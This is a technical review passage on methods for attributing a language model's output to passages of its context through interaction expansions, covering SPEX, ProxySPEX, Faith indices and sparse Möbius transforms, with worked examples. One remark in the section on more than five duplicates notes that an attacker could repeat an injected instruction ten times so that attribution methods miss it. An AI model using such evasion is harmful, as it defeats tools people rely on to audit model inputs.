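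Most of this noise comes from the many small interactions that a sparse surrogate leaves out, which act like random errors in a search for the large ones. Little of it comes from repeated measurements, because a language model gives nearly the same probability each time it processes the same prompt. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues proved that a version of their search for large Möbius coefficients tolerates noise under certain assumptions. The later SPEX paper reports that the method failed in practice because the overlapping Möbius terms amplified the noise, so Kang and colleagues switched to the Fourier expansion for SPEX.

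Converting the result back to Möbius coefficients can reintroduce the problem. For a set R, the conversion adds up the errors in the Fourier coefficients of R and all larger sets that contain it, then multiplies the total by 2^|R|. An error of 0.01 in the Fourier coefficient of a set of five thus becomes an error of 0.32. A surrogate with few terms limits the accumulation, because most of the larger sets have a coefficient of exactly zero, but the Möbius coefficients of large sets still deserve less trust than those of single passages and pairs.

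### Adding terms for duplicates

AND–OR expansions give duplicates a term of their own. Each set S has an AND coefficient, which counts if the mask keeps all of S, and an OR coefficient, which counts if it keeps at least one passage from S:

f(T) = b + Σ_{S ⊆ T} I_and(S) + Σ_{S ∩ T ≠ ∅} I_or(S)

Both sums exclude the empty set, and b is f(∅). An AND or an OR of any number of passages is now one term with coefficient 1.

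To compute the coefficients, one first splits f into two functions that add up to it, f = f_and + f_or. The AND coefficients are the Möbius coefficients of f_and. The OR coefficients come from the same formula with the masks reversed:

I_or(S) = −Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |L|) f_or(N∖L)

Here N is the set of all passages, and N∖L is the set that remains after removing L. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with "kept" and "removed" swapped and the sign reversed. The same symmetry gives k duplicates and k jointly necessary passages equal linear weights.

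The combined expansion is not unique, because it has 2(2^d − 1) coefficients and a constant but only 2^d values of f to fit. For example, an OR of two passages can be rewritten as m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, and the AND and OR terms for a single passage are identical. Choosing one expansion therefore requires a rule for splitting f into an AND part and an OR part. Qin and colleagues start with half of f in each part, then move some amount between them for each mask, choosing the amounts that minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. This favours explanations with few terms. For two or more perfect duplicates, it picks the single OR term.

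The rule doesn't always settle the matter. In the running example, the smallest possible sum of absolute coefficients is 3, and two quite different expansions reach it:

f = AB + A′B − AA′B

f = B + OR(A, A′) − OR(A, A′, B)

Any weighted average of the two is just as good by this rule. A program's search method determines which one it returns. The expansion also has no single term for "B and at least one of A and A′", so mixed patterns still need several terms that partly cancel.

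### How many terms language models need

Three papers from 2026 use AND–OR expansions to study language models. All three work with words instead of sentences or documents and rely on running the model on every combination of the selected words.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, selected ten meaningful words from each prompt and kept the rest fixed. They replaced the embeddings of masked words with a neutral vector and recorded the logit of the next token. Masking every combination of ten words takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs of the model. Finding the coefficients then took 30 to 60 seconds. They also allowed an error for each mask of up to 1 per cent of the difference in output between the full input and the fully masked one, so that they wouldn't have to add terms for tiny fluctuations.

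*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to answers of several tokens by adding up the tokens' logits. If an answer contains two statements, each a single token that depends on its own passage, this sum shows no interaction between the passages, whereas ContextCite's logit of the whole answer's probability shows a false one. Qin and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, masking words in the question and the options while leaving the template unchanged.

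All three papers cite or prove a theorem that the expansion matches the model on every masked input, and they present this as support for the expansion's faithfulness. But the theorem holds for any function of the mask, even one that assigns a random number to each of the 2^d masked inputs, so it gives no information about language models. The important question is whether a small share of the terms is enough to approximate the model's response.

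The evidence for this is fairly good on short inputs. Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report that an input usually has 50 to 150 interactions, which is about 2 to 7 per cent of the 2,046 AND and OR terms possible with ten words. Lou and colleagues pooled the interactions from 20 prompts in each of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in every case the sizes dropped sharply after the largest few. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with 20 inputs in each of four settings. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the largest 3 to 5 per cent of terms nearly reproduced the model's output on all masks.

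In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues tested the plain Möbius expansion on a breast cancer classifier and two language tasks, each with about 20 inputs. Only a few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were needed to reach an R² close to 1. This is sparse enough to help an algorithm, but thousands of interactions are too many for a person to read as an explanation.

There is also some theory. Both Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues rely on a theorem that guarantees few large AND interactions under three conditions:

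- no interaction involves more than a certain number of inputs;
- the average output rises as masks keep more inputs;
- the average output with k′ inputs, measured from the fully masked input, is at least (k′/k)^p times the average with k inputs, for some constant p and every k′ below k.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Two jointly necessary passages violate the last condition, because a context with only one of them gives no support. Yet their expansion has a single term.

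Even when the sum has few terms, they can change substantially with the prompt's formatting. Qin and colleagues changed only letter case and separators in the prompt template and compared the large interactions before and after. In examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of these interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Interactions among few words were more stable than those among many. An individual interaction may therefore accurately describe the model's response to one prompt without persisting when the same question is formatted differently.

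Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same prompt. The models shared 2 to 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 belonged to only one of them, and the effects of the unshared interactions largely cancelled out. They suggest that such cancelling interactions behave like noise, and Zhang and colleagues interpret cancellation the same way when they track interactions during fine-tuning. This may often be right, but cancellation can also come from the choice of expansion. The running example contains no noise, yet both of its shortest expansions have two positive terms and a negative one.

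These results leave uncertain how sparse the interactions among passages in a long prompt are. Testing every combination of 20 passages would take about a million model runs. Varying only ten passages and holding the others fixed measures something different, because a passage with a duplicate among the fixed ones would seem to have no effect.

### Best fits of limited order

If sets of more than t passages matter little, one can leave them out and fit the best coefficients for the remaining sets. Keeping the Möbius coefficients up to order t instead can give very wrong predictions. For five duplicate passages, the Möbius terms up to order 2 predict 5 − 10 = −5 for the full context, where f is 1.

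Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, which Tsai and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead choose the coefficients c(S) that minimise

Σ_T μ(T) [ f(T) − Σ_{S ⊆ T, |S| ≤ t} c(S) ]²

where μ(T) is the weight of a mask. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally. It therefore gives the same predictions as the Fourier expansion with all terms above order t removed, and for t = 1 it is the least-squares linear surrogate. Faith-Shap uses Kernel SHAP's weights and requires exact predictions for the full and empty contexts. For t = 1, it gives the Shapley scores.

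The table shows their predictions for five perfect duplicates.

| Copies kept | True f | Linear surrogate | Faith-Banzhaf, t = 2 | Faith-Shap, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Adding pairwise terms with Faith-Banzhaf raises R² from 0.16 to 0.48, but the predicted loss from removing all five copies is still 0.31. Pairwise Fourier terms have the same sign in the full and empty contexts, so they can't change the difference between the two. They also make the prediction worse for a single deletion from the full context. The true change is zero, but the linear surrogate predicts a fall of 0.06 and Faith-Banzhaf predicts a rise of 0.19.

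Faith-Shap correctly predicts a loss of 1 when all five copies disappear, but its R² on random masks is −0.45, worse than always predicting the mean. Faith-Banzhaf is the right choice for predicting random deletions, and Faith-Shap for dividing up the total difference between the full and empty contexts.

The coefficients also depend on t. Faith-Banzhaf gives each copy a weight of 0.0625 when t = 1, but when t = 2 it gives each copy 0.3125 and each pair −0.125. A passage's individual weight in a surrogate with interactions is therefore not comparable with its weight in a linear one. Getting a single score per passage requires a further rule for dividing each interaction among its members.

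Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare Faith-Shap with Shapley–Taylor, another index that meets several of the same basic requirements. Shapley–Taylor uses the exact Möbius coefficients for sets smaller than t and assigns everything else to sets of size t. With five duplicates and t = 2, it gives each copy 1 and each pair −0.4, while Faith-Shap gives 0.6 and −0.2. The coefficients sum to 1 under both indices. They differ only because the indices have different requirements for what a coefficient should mean.

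All these methods need a coefficient for every set of up to t passages. With 100 passages, there are 4,950 pairs, which is manageable, but about 79 million sets of up to five. In the SPEX paper, Kang and colleagues found that Faith-Banzhaf could compete with SPEX on faithfulness when it included high-order interactions, but that its computation grew rapidly. They note that an existing benchmark for such interaction indices includes no dataset with more than 20 inputs, and 20 inputs form only 21,699 sets of up to five.

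The main obstacle is the size of the regression, not the number of model runs. As a rule, LASSO needs a number of masks proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate terms, so going from 100 candidates to 79 million would take only about four times as many masks if the number of terms that matter stayed the same. But with 1,000 masks, the regression would need a table of 79 billion entries, almost all for combinations that have no effect. Methods for long contexts therefore use designed masks or boosted trees to find the few important sets without listing all the others.

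## Finding interactions with designed masks

A search can avoid listing every possible set of passages if its masks follow a pattern. Combining the model outputs in the right way then gives the sum of many coefficients, which shows whether any of them is large. A group at UC Berkeley has published two such algorithms, one that looks for Möbius coefficients and another, SPEX, that looks for Fourier coefficients.

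### Sorting Möbius coefficients into bins

The sparse Möbius transform, which Kang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Understand*, starts by choosing b groups of passages, which may overlap. It runs the model on all 2^b masks that remove some of these groups and keep everything else. With two groups, G₁ and G₂, there are four masks, and one can combine their values as

f(all) − f(without G₁) − f(without G₂) + f(without G₁ and G₂)

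This is the interaction formula with groups in place of single passages. It equals the sum of a(S) over every set S that overlaps both groups. Similar combinations give the sums for sets that overlap only G₁, only G₂, or neither. Each coefficient falls into one of four bins, depending on which groups its set overlaps. With b groups, there are 2^b bins.

If only a few coefficients are far from zero, some bins will contain exactly one of them. To identify the set of passages that coefficient belongs to, the algorithm runs all the masks again with an extra group of passages removed. This eliminates every coefficient whose set overlaps the extra group. If a bin contains a single coefficient, the bin's total either stays the same or becomes zero. Any other change means the bin contains several.

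Each extra group tests whether the unknown set overlaps it. This is group testing, which Dorfman proposed for finding soldiers with syphilis from pooled blood samples. If the unknown set is a single passage out of six, three tests are enough to identify it. The first removes passages 1 to 4, the second removes passages 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third removes passages 1, 3 and 5. Each passage gives a different pattern of results. For sets of up to t passages out of d, the number of tests grows in proportion to t log d, while removing passages one at a time would take d tests.

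When two large coefficients fall in the same bin, the algorithm can't separate them, so it repeats the procedure with several different groupings. If a coefficient is alone in its bin in one grouping, the algorithm can subtract it from the bin it shares in another, which may leave a second coefficient alone there. Since the number of bins has to grow with the number K of non-zero coefficients, the total number of masks is O(Kt log d). The algorithm fixes all the masks in advance, so the model runs can happen in parallel.

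In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 non-zero coefficients, Kang and colleagues recovered the function exactly from about 100,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks. They also prove that the chance of failure goes to zero as the number of inputs grows. For this proof, they assume that the non-zero coefficients belong to sets drawn uniformly at random from all sets of up to t inputs. For the version that allows for noise, they also assume that these coefficients all have the same absolute value.

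On real models with about 20 inputs, the sparse Möbius transform was up to twice as faithful as Shapley and Banzhaf scores with the same number of terms. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Kang and colleagues refined its coefficients with LASSO but used the largest Shapley and Banzhaf scores as they were. The gain was small on multiple-choice questions with sentences as inputs, the task most like context attribution. Kang and colleagues think this is because a single sentence usually contained the answer.

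### Duplicates and randomly placed coefficients

Duplicates don't fit the assumption that nonzero Möbius coefficients fall at random locations. Three perfect duplicates have seven nonzero coefficients, one for every non-empty subset of the three. With 100 passages, there are about 167,000 sets of up to three, and nearly all of them are triples. Seven sets drawn at random would include a single-passage set less than 1 per cent of the time, but the duplicates' seven sets include three.

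Kang and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions may be nested like this and suggest that a better algorithm could exploit the nesting. Nesting is a problem for their own algorithm because a set and its subsets overlap many of the same groups, so they often share a bin.

Nested terms can also look like a single coefficient. Suppose two duplicates belong to exactly the same groups. Their coefficients of 1, 1 and −1 then share a bin and add up to 1. If the extra groups contain one passage each, removing either copy leaves the total at 1. No test changes the total, so the algorithm would identify the bin's contents as a single coefficient belonging to the empty set.

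In *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) call the earlier assumption restrictive and remove it by choosing each mask based on previous results. Their search starts from f(all), the sum of all the coefficients. It splits this sum by removing a group of passages, drops any part that equals zero, and continues with the rest. The non-zero coefficients can be anywhere, but they must not cancel out within a part.

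With duplicates, the coefficients of all sets containing a given copy cancel, because they sum to its leave-one-out score, which is zero. The search would discard one copy after another until only one remained, and would give that one a coefficient of 1. For two duplicates, this surrogate has an R² of −0.33 on random masks, worse than always predicting the mean.

Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient search is possible without the condition on cancellation. Their algorithms also need exact values of f. They tested the algorithms on networks taken from digital circuits and cell metabolism, not on language models.

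### How SPEX forms its bins

Kang and colleagues based SPEX on the Fourier expansion because the Möbius version amplified noise. SPEX still uses bins, but it sorts coefficients into them by whether counts are odd or even.

SPEX first draws b random masks, each of which keeps or removes each passage with equal probability. It then makes one combined mask from each of the 2^b subsets of these masks, keeping a passage if an odd number of masks in the subset keep it. With b = 8, this gives 256 masks, and a typical one removes about half the context.

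Every set S has a label consisting of b entries. Each entry records whether one of the b starting masks keeps an odd or an even number of the passages in S. Two sets with the same label have the same sign in all 2^b masks, so these masks cannot tell them apart. A Fourier transform of the 2^b values of f gives one total for each label j:

U(j) = Σ F(S), summed over all sets S with label j

With 100 passages and 256 labels, each bin typically contains 2⁹² sets. The method works if nearly all of their coefficients are close to zero and at most one is large.

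SPEX identifies the set with the large coefficient by shifting the masks. A shift toggles some of the passages in every mask, so that a mask that kept one of them now removes it, and vice versa. The coefficient of a set S changes sign if S contains an odd number of the toggled passages, and otherwise stays the same. So if one coefficient dominates a bin, the bin's total changes sign only when that coefficient's set contains an odd number of the toggled passages.

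### A case with four passages

As a simple artificial example, suppose a context has four passages and f has only two non-zero Fourier coefficients, 4 for the pair {1, 3} and −1 for passage 2 alone. Let the two starting masks be 1100 and 0110. Their combinations are 0000, 1100, 0110 and 1010, where f equals 3, −3, −3 and 3 respectively.

Both sets have the label (odd, odd), because each contains one passage from {1, 2} and one from {2, 3}. The total for this label is

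[ f(0000) − f(1100) − f(0110) + f(1010) ] / 4 = 3

which is 4 − 1. The other three totals are zero. Toggling one passage at a time changes the total as follows.

| Passage toggled | Total | Sign changed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | |
| 1 | −5 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | No |
| 3 | −5 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | No |

The sign changes only for passages 1 and 3, so the dominant set is {1, 3}. The smaller coefficient changes the size of the totals but not their signs. Reversing the sign changes and averaging the four shifted totals gives an estimate of 4.5 for the coefficient; the true value is 4.

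Subtracting this estimate from all five totals, with the appropriate sign each time, leaves −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The sign now differs from the first only when passage 2 is toggled, so the second set contains only passage 2. Its estimated coefficient is −0.75. Subtracting that improves the estimate for the pair to 4.125, and with further rounds the two estimates approach 4 and −1.

SPEX does the same with many bins. It uses three independent collections of starting masks, so two sets of passages that share a bin in one collection will probably fall in different bins in another. It accepts a decoded set only if the set's label matches the bin. It then subtracts the set's coefficient from the corresponding bin in each collection and tries to decode the bins again, repeating until no new sets appear.

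The method doesn't reduce the number of runs in the small example, because four masks with five versions of each make 20 runs and only 16 different masks exist. It needs fewer runs than testing every mask when the context is longer.

### Using an error-correcting code

Toggling passages one at a time takes d shifts. SPEX needs fewer because it toggles groups of passages chosen using a BCH code. Such codes protect digital messages by adding check bits, each of which records whether a certain set of message bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A decoder can then correct up to t wrong bits.

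In SPEX, the message is the set S written as a row of d zeros and ones. Each shift provides one check bit, but the message itself is unknown. SPEX fills it in with zeros and gives the result to the decoder, which treats every passage in S as an error to be corrected. Smaller coefficients in the same bin can also flip some of the check bits. Kang and colleagues show that decoding succeeds if

(passages in S) + (wrong check bits) ≤ t

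SPEX uses t = 5, so its decoder can correct up to five bits. It can therefore recover a pair of passages despite three wrong signs, but can recover a set of five only if every sign is right. When decoding fails, SPEX also tries changing the check bits whose totals were closest to zero, since their signs are the least certain. This helps with noise but not with larger sets, because the decoder still cannot fill in six missing passages.

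Kang and colleagues based SPEX on an earlier algorithm that they say failed on every problem in their paper. They made several changes to cope with noise but left the theory of the new version for future work, so SPEX has not been proven to find the large coefficients.

### The number of model runs

With C sets of starting masks and p shifts, SPEX uses up to

C(p + 1)2^b

masks. The extra 1 is for the unshifted masks. Kang and colleagues use C = 3 and b = 8. For contexts of 93 to 215 passages, the code with t = 5 needs 40 shifts, so the total is 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give a lower figure of about 20,000 for 100 passages. The difference may come from the SPEX paper's rough formula, C2^b t log d, which gives about 17,700 with a natural logarithm.

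Even the lower figure is nearly 80 times the largest number of masks that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried with ContextCite. But the number grows slowly with context length, and 1,000 passages need 43,008 masks. Reducing b to 6 cuts the total for 100 passages to 7,872, but each collection then has only 64 bins, so more coefficients collide.

SPEX is unnecessary for very short contexts. With 14 passages, its budget is 21,504 masks, but only 16,384 exist, so one could run the model on all of them and compute every coefficient exactly.

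### More than five duplicates

SPEX can represent the running example exactly, because no interaction among B, A and A′ involves more than three passages. It can also represent up to five perfect duplicates. For larger groups, the decoder cannot recover some of the coefficients. Even if SPEX found all the others, its R² would be at most 0.98 for six duplicates, 0.85 for eight and 0.62 for ten.

Finding the others becomes difficult well before that. If a fact raises f by a and k passages state it, every coefficient except the constant has size a/2^k. Let σ be the standard deviation of everything else that affects f. With 256 bins, the unrelated coefficients in a bin typically add up to about σ/16. With five copies, each coefficient is a/32, so a has to be well above 2σ before most of the signs are right. Each additional copy doubles the required a. Adding 2 to b would halve it but take four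 times as many model runs.

With ten copies, there are 1,024 coefficients and only 256 bins. SPEX's labeling method spreads these coefficients evenly over the bins they occupy, so each one shares its bin with at least three others. Apart from the constant, all the coefficients are the same size. No bin therefore has a dominant coefficient that belongs to the copies, and decoding cannot start.

The same limits apply to jointly necessary passages, because their Fourier coefficients have the same sizes. This is a drawback of leaving the Möbius expansion, which represents ten jointly necessary passages with a single term.

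Groups this large may be rare in retrieved documents, but an attacker can easily create them. An instruction repeated ten times would probably be as hard for SPEX to detect as for a linear surrogate.

### Predictions on random masks

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 HotpotQA questions with sentences as passages, 100 DROP questions with words as passages, and 160 film reviews, also split into words. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered the questions, and DistilBERT, a smaller model, classified the reviews.

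For HotpotQA, R² on random masks, averaged within groups of similar length, was:

| Sentences | SPEX | Linear | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – |
| 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | – | – |

The linear column is for a regression with a mild penalty on large weights, and the last three are for Faith-Banzhaf surrogates. A dash means Kang and colleagues did not run the method at that length.

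All the methods had the same large number of masks, so a shortage of data does not explain the linear surrogate's lower scores. Those scores show that the model's response to these masks was not additive in average log-probability per token, although the ceiling on that scale may account for part of the gap.

It is less clear from the table whether SPEX's search is worthwhile. Between 16 and 63 sentences, a surrogate that includes every pair or triple did slightly better than SPEX. Above that range, the table has no such surrogate for comparison. With 100 sentences and 31,488 masks, a pairwise regression would need a table of about 160 million entries, which an ordinary server can hold in memory. Kang and colleagues say that fitting low-order Fourier terms directly is feasible when contexts are not too long, and that a more refined SPEX would choose between the two approaches. For HotpotQA,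 the missing pairwise comparison matters more than the comparison with linear scores.

The case for SPEX is stronger with longer inputs. On DROP paragraphs of 128 to 255 words, its R² was 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the linear surrogate. On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, which contain at least half a million word pairs, SPEX scored 0.71 and the linear surrogate 0.59. Kang and colleagues summarise the improvement over linear methods on long inputs as up to 20 per cent. In their detailed results, SPEX's R² at these lengths is 0.04 to 0.24 higher than the linear surrogate's.

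The surrogates were also sparse. For HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX kept an average of 73 terms. But an R² of 0.63 leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained after over 27,000 model runs. The rest could come from interactions of more than five sentences or from many small ones, and the results don't show which.

### Removing the most influential passages

In a second test, Kang and colleagues used the surrogate to choose, for each r, the r passages whose joint removal should change f the most. They then removed these passages from the full context and measured the actual change as a share of f's original value.

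A surrogate with interactions has an advantage here because it can choose passages as a group. Suppose three duplicates together add 1 to f, and three unrelated passages each add 0.3. Each duplicate has a linear weight of only 0.25, so a linear surrogate would remove the three unrelated passages and lower f by 0.9. A surrogate with the right interaction terms would remove the three duplicates and lower f by 1.

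SPEX beat all other methods, including those with pairwise terms, on HotpotQA and DROP for inputs of 32 to 63 passages, and it beat the linear methods on longer inputs. On the film reviews, it was about as good as the pairwise methods. These results are better evidence of its practical value than the R² table, where the pairwise surrogate predicted random masks slightly better than SPEX at 32 to 63 sentences. But the measure counts any change in f, so removing passages that had made the answer less likely also raises a method's score.

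The reruns published since then appear to come from the same group. Butler and colleagues repeated both tests on HotpotQA and DROP with 8-billion-parameter Llama models and fewer masks. They found SPEX competitive with a linear surrogate only at larger mask counts.

### Agreement with human annotators

HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences that a reader needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues compared these with the ten most important interactions found by each method. If S* is the set of marked sentences and Sᵢ is the i-th most important set, the recovery rate is

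(1/10) Σᵢ |S* ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|

with the sum running over the top ten sets. No question in this test needed more than three sentences, so the comparison was with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap surrogates that include sets of up to three. SPEX had the highest recovery rate at every number of masks and needed fewer masks to get close to its best result.

This measure does not require a method to find any interactions. Any set of one or more marked sentences counts as a perfect match. Three marked sentences form seven such sets, so a method can score well by listing combinations of the same three sentences. A method that scores sentences only one at a time could get at most 0.3, even if it ranked all three at the top.

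In one example with 128 sentences, the three marked sentences formed the most important third-order interaction. There are 341,376 possible triples, so SPEX did not pick out these sentences by luck, but one example cannot show how often SPEX finds the marked sentences.

A large third-order term on its own shows only that the effects of the three sentences aren't additive. It doesn't show that the model combined the three facts, because in the idealised case the triple's Fourier coefficient is −1/8 whether the answer needs all three passages or any one of them is enough.

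Human labels can't settle this either, since the model may have already learned one of the facts or used a shortcut. Agreement with the annotators is good evidence that SPEX finds relevant sentences in a long context, but weak evidence about how the model used them. A low recovery rate would be just as ambiguous, since the method could have failed or the model could have reached its answer differently from a person.

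*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which proposes standards for evaluating interpretability methods, notes that SPEX relied on this overlap to connect its output to existing knowledge. It adds that researchers still find complex interactions between words or phrases hard to interpret.

Testing the three marked sentences directly would take only eight runs, one for each combination of them, with the other 125 sentences left in place. The runs would show which combinations are enough for the model to still give the same answer, and so what roles the three sentences play in the full prompt. SPEX's coefficients instead average over masks that remove about half of the prompt.

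### Checking an explanation by changing the prompt

Kang and colleagues followed up one of their explanations with an experiment. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. The last sentence warns that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model has to decide whether it is true that you should not pull the lever.

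OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the trolley problem. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by rewording the prompt.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative coefficients to many individual words in the last sentence, while Shapley scores attributed the errors mostly to "pulling" and "lever". When Kang and colleagues removed the last sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent, which supports SPEX's explanation over the Shapley scores. The rise is surprising because the sentence gives an extra reason not to pull the lever.

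The experiment provides less evidence about the value of interactions, because a linear surrogate fitted to enough random masks estimates the same single-word effects and should have identified the same sentence.

### Replacing passages instead of deleting them

In their HotpotQA and DROP tests, Kang and colleagues replaced passages with a marker for an unknown word, whereas ContextCite deletes them. With the marker, the input shows that something is missing, and a typical mask of a 100-sentence context leaves about 50 gaps.

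The markers themselves could affect f. If the answer's probability fell faster as gaps accumulated, each passage's effect would depend on how many others were missing. This would create small interactions among all the passages, even if their contents were unrelated. Because these interactions would not be sparse, SPEX would leave most of them out, which would lower its R².

The HotpotQA prompts also gave each article's title before its text. Since only the articles' sentences served as passages, the titles presumably stayed in the prompt when sentences were removed. A title often names the person or thing that connects two documents, so the model could sometimes have connected them without the removed sentences.

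SPEX doesn't depend on this choice, so one could run it with real deletions. Until someone does, its results on HotpotQA are not direct evidence about what happens when a retrieval system leaves a document out.

### When the coefficients are not sparse

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse, because most bins then contain several coefficients of similar size, leaving few bins from which decoding can start. Checking R² on fresh masks can detect this and adds few model runs. However, a low R² can result from either too many interactions in the context or too small a budget, and repeating the search with a larger b multiplies an already high number of model runs.

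SPEX needs so many runs partly because it chooses every mask in advance. It uses the same number of runs on a context in which two sentences matter as on one with dozens of interactions. Kang and colleagues suggest that later algorithms could use the first results to choose the remaining masks.

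## Finding interactions with boosted trees

Butler and colleagues presented ProxySPEX at NeurIPS in 2025. It looks for the same Fourier coefficients as SPEX but needs only about a tenth of the model runs. It draws random masks instead of designing them, fits many small decision trees to the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees instead of decoding signs. The trees serve as a proxy for the language model and take less compute to run.

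### Fitting the trees

Each mask keeps each passage with probability 1/2, as in ContextCite, and the program records f for every mask. Someone who has already run ContextCite can therefore reuse those model runs and add more. SPEX can't reuse them because it needs masks with a particular structure.

A decision tree sorts the masks into groups and predicts one value of f for each group. For the running example, where the answer needs B and either A or A′, one tree is enough:

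- If the mask removes B, predict 0.
- If it keeps B and A, predict 1.
- If it keeps B and A′ but removes A, predict 1.
- If it keeps B but removes A and A′, predict 0.

The program builds a tree one split at a time. For each passage, it tries dividing the masks by whether they keep that passage, then chooses the division that reduces the squared error most. It then repeats the search within each half. In the running example, splitting on B removes 60 per cent of the variance of f, while splitting on either A or A′ removes only 7 per cent, so the program splits on B first.

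One tree can't describe a long context well, because each split roughly halves the number of masks available for the next. Gradient boosting combines many trees instead. It starts with the mean of f, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's predictions, and repeats. Butler and colleagues used between 500 and 5,000 trees and added 1 or 10 per cent of each tree's predictions. They chose these settings by cross-validation, which tests each setting on masks left out of the fit and needs no extra model runs.

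### Extracting the coefficients

A tree's splits and predictions determine its Fourier coefficients exactly. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025) uses this fact to compute Shapley scores, and ProxySPEX takes its extraction step from that paper.

The calculation starts at the ends of the branches, where each prediction is a constant, and works back to the first split. Suppose a split divides the masks by passage i. Let L(S) be the coefficients of the branch for masks that remove i, and R(S) those of the branch for masks that keep it. The coefficients of the two branches together are

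F(S) = [ L(S) + R(S) ] / 2

F(S ∪ {i}) = [ L(S) − R(S) ] / 2

In the running example, the last split is on A′, with predictions of 0 and 1. This gives a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for A′. The split before it is on A, and the branch that keeps A always predicts 1. Combining the two branches gives a constant of 3/4 and coefficients of −1/4 for A, A′ and the pair AA′. The tree predicts 0 for masks that remove B, and including this branch gives a constant of 3/8, a coefficient of −3/8 for B, and coefficients of 1/8 or −1/8 for the other six sets. These are the eight coefficients of the exact Fourier expansion.

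Each coefficient of a sum of trees is the sum of the matching coefficients of the individual trees, so the program computes each tree's coefficients separately and adds them. It then keeps only the largest coefficients. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as keeping the fewest coefficients that account for at least 95 per cent of the sum of the squared coefficients.

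An optional last step fits a regression to the original masks using only these terms, with a penalty on large coefficients. This can correct sizes that the trees estimated badly, but it can't restore a term that the trees missed or the cutoff removed.

### Tree depth and the order of interactions

The depth of a tree is the largest number of splits on any path from the first split to a prediction. A tree of depth d contains no interaction among more than d passages. To see why, write each prediction as its value times one factor for every split on its path, using mᵢ if the path keeps passage i and 1 − mᵢ if it removes it. The third rule in the running example contributes

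B(1 − A)A′ = A′B − AA′B

Multiplying out the factors for a path can produce terms involving any of the passages on that path, but no others. A tree of depth d therefore can't represent an interaction among more than d passages. Adding trees doesn't raise this limit, although different trees can capture interactions among different sets of passages. With a depth of 1, each tree splits on a single passage, so the sum is an ordinary linear surrogate.

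Butler and colleagues tried depths of 3 and 5 and trees with no fixed depth limit. With a limit of 5, the best possible R² for ten perfect duplicates is 0.62, the same as for SPEX. Even without a limit, the number of masks restricts the depth, because ten levels of splits divide 1,329 masks into groups of about one mask each.

### The hierarchy assumption

Because trees add one passage at a time, they find a large interaction most easily if some of its subsets also have large coefficients. Butler and colleagues call this property hierarchy. One of their measures, the direct subset rate, looks at the K largest Fourier coefficients in absolute value. For each set S among them, one drops each passage in turn and counts how many of the resulting sets are also in the top K:

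DSR = (1/K) Σ_S (number of passages i in S for which S∖{i} is in the top K) / |S|

The empty set has no passage to drop and counts as 1.

Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Dropping the only passage from {1} or {2} leaves ∅, which is on the list, so both sets count as 1. ∅ also counts as 1. The pair {1, 3} counts as 1/2, because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4, or 7/8.

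The staircase rate is the share of sets that one can build up one passage at a time without leaving the top K. It equals 1 in this example, since adding passage 3 to {1} gives {1, 3}. The strong hierarchy rate is stricter and counts only sets whose subsets are all in the top K. It equals 3/4, because {1, 3} is in the top K but {3} is not.

Butler and colleagues measured hierarchy on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, which DistilBERT classified as positive or negative, and on captioned photographs from MS-COCO. For the photographs, they used CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match, and treated image patches and caption words as inputs. The direct subset rate was above 80 per cent and the staircase rate close to 100 per cent. The strong hierarchy rate was lower and fell somewhat as K grew.

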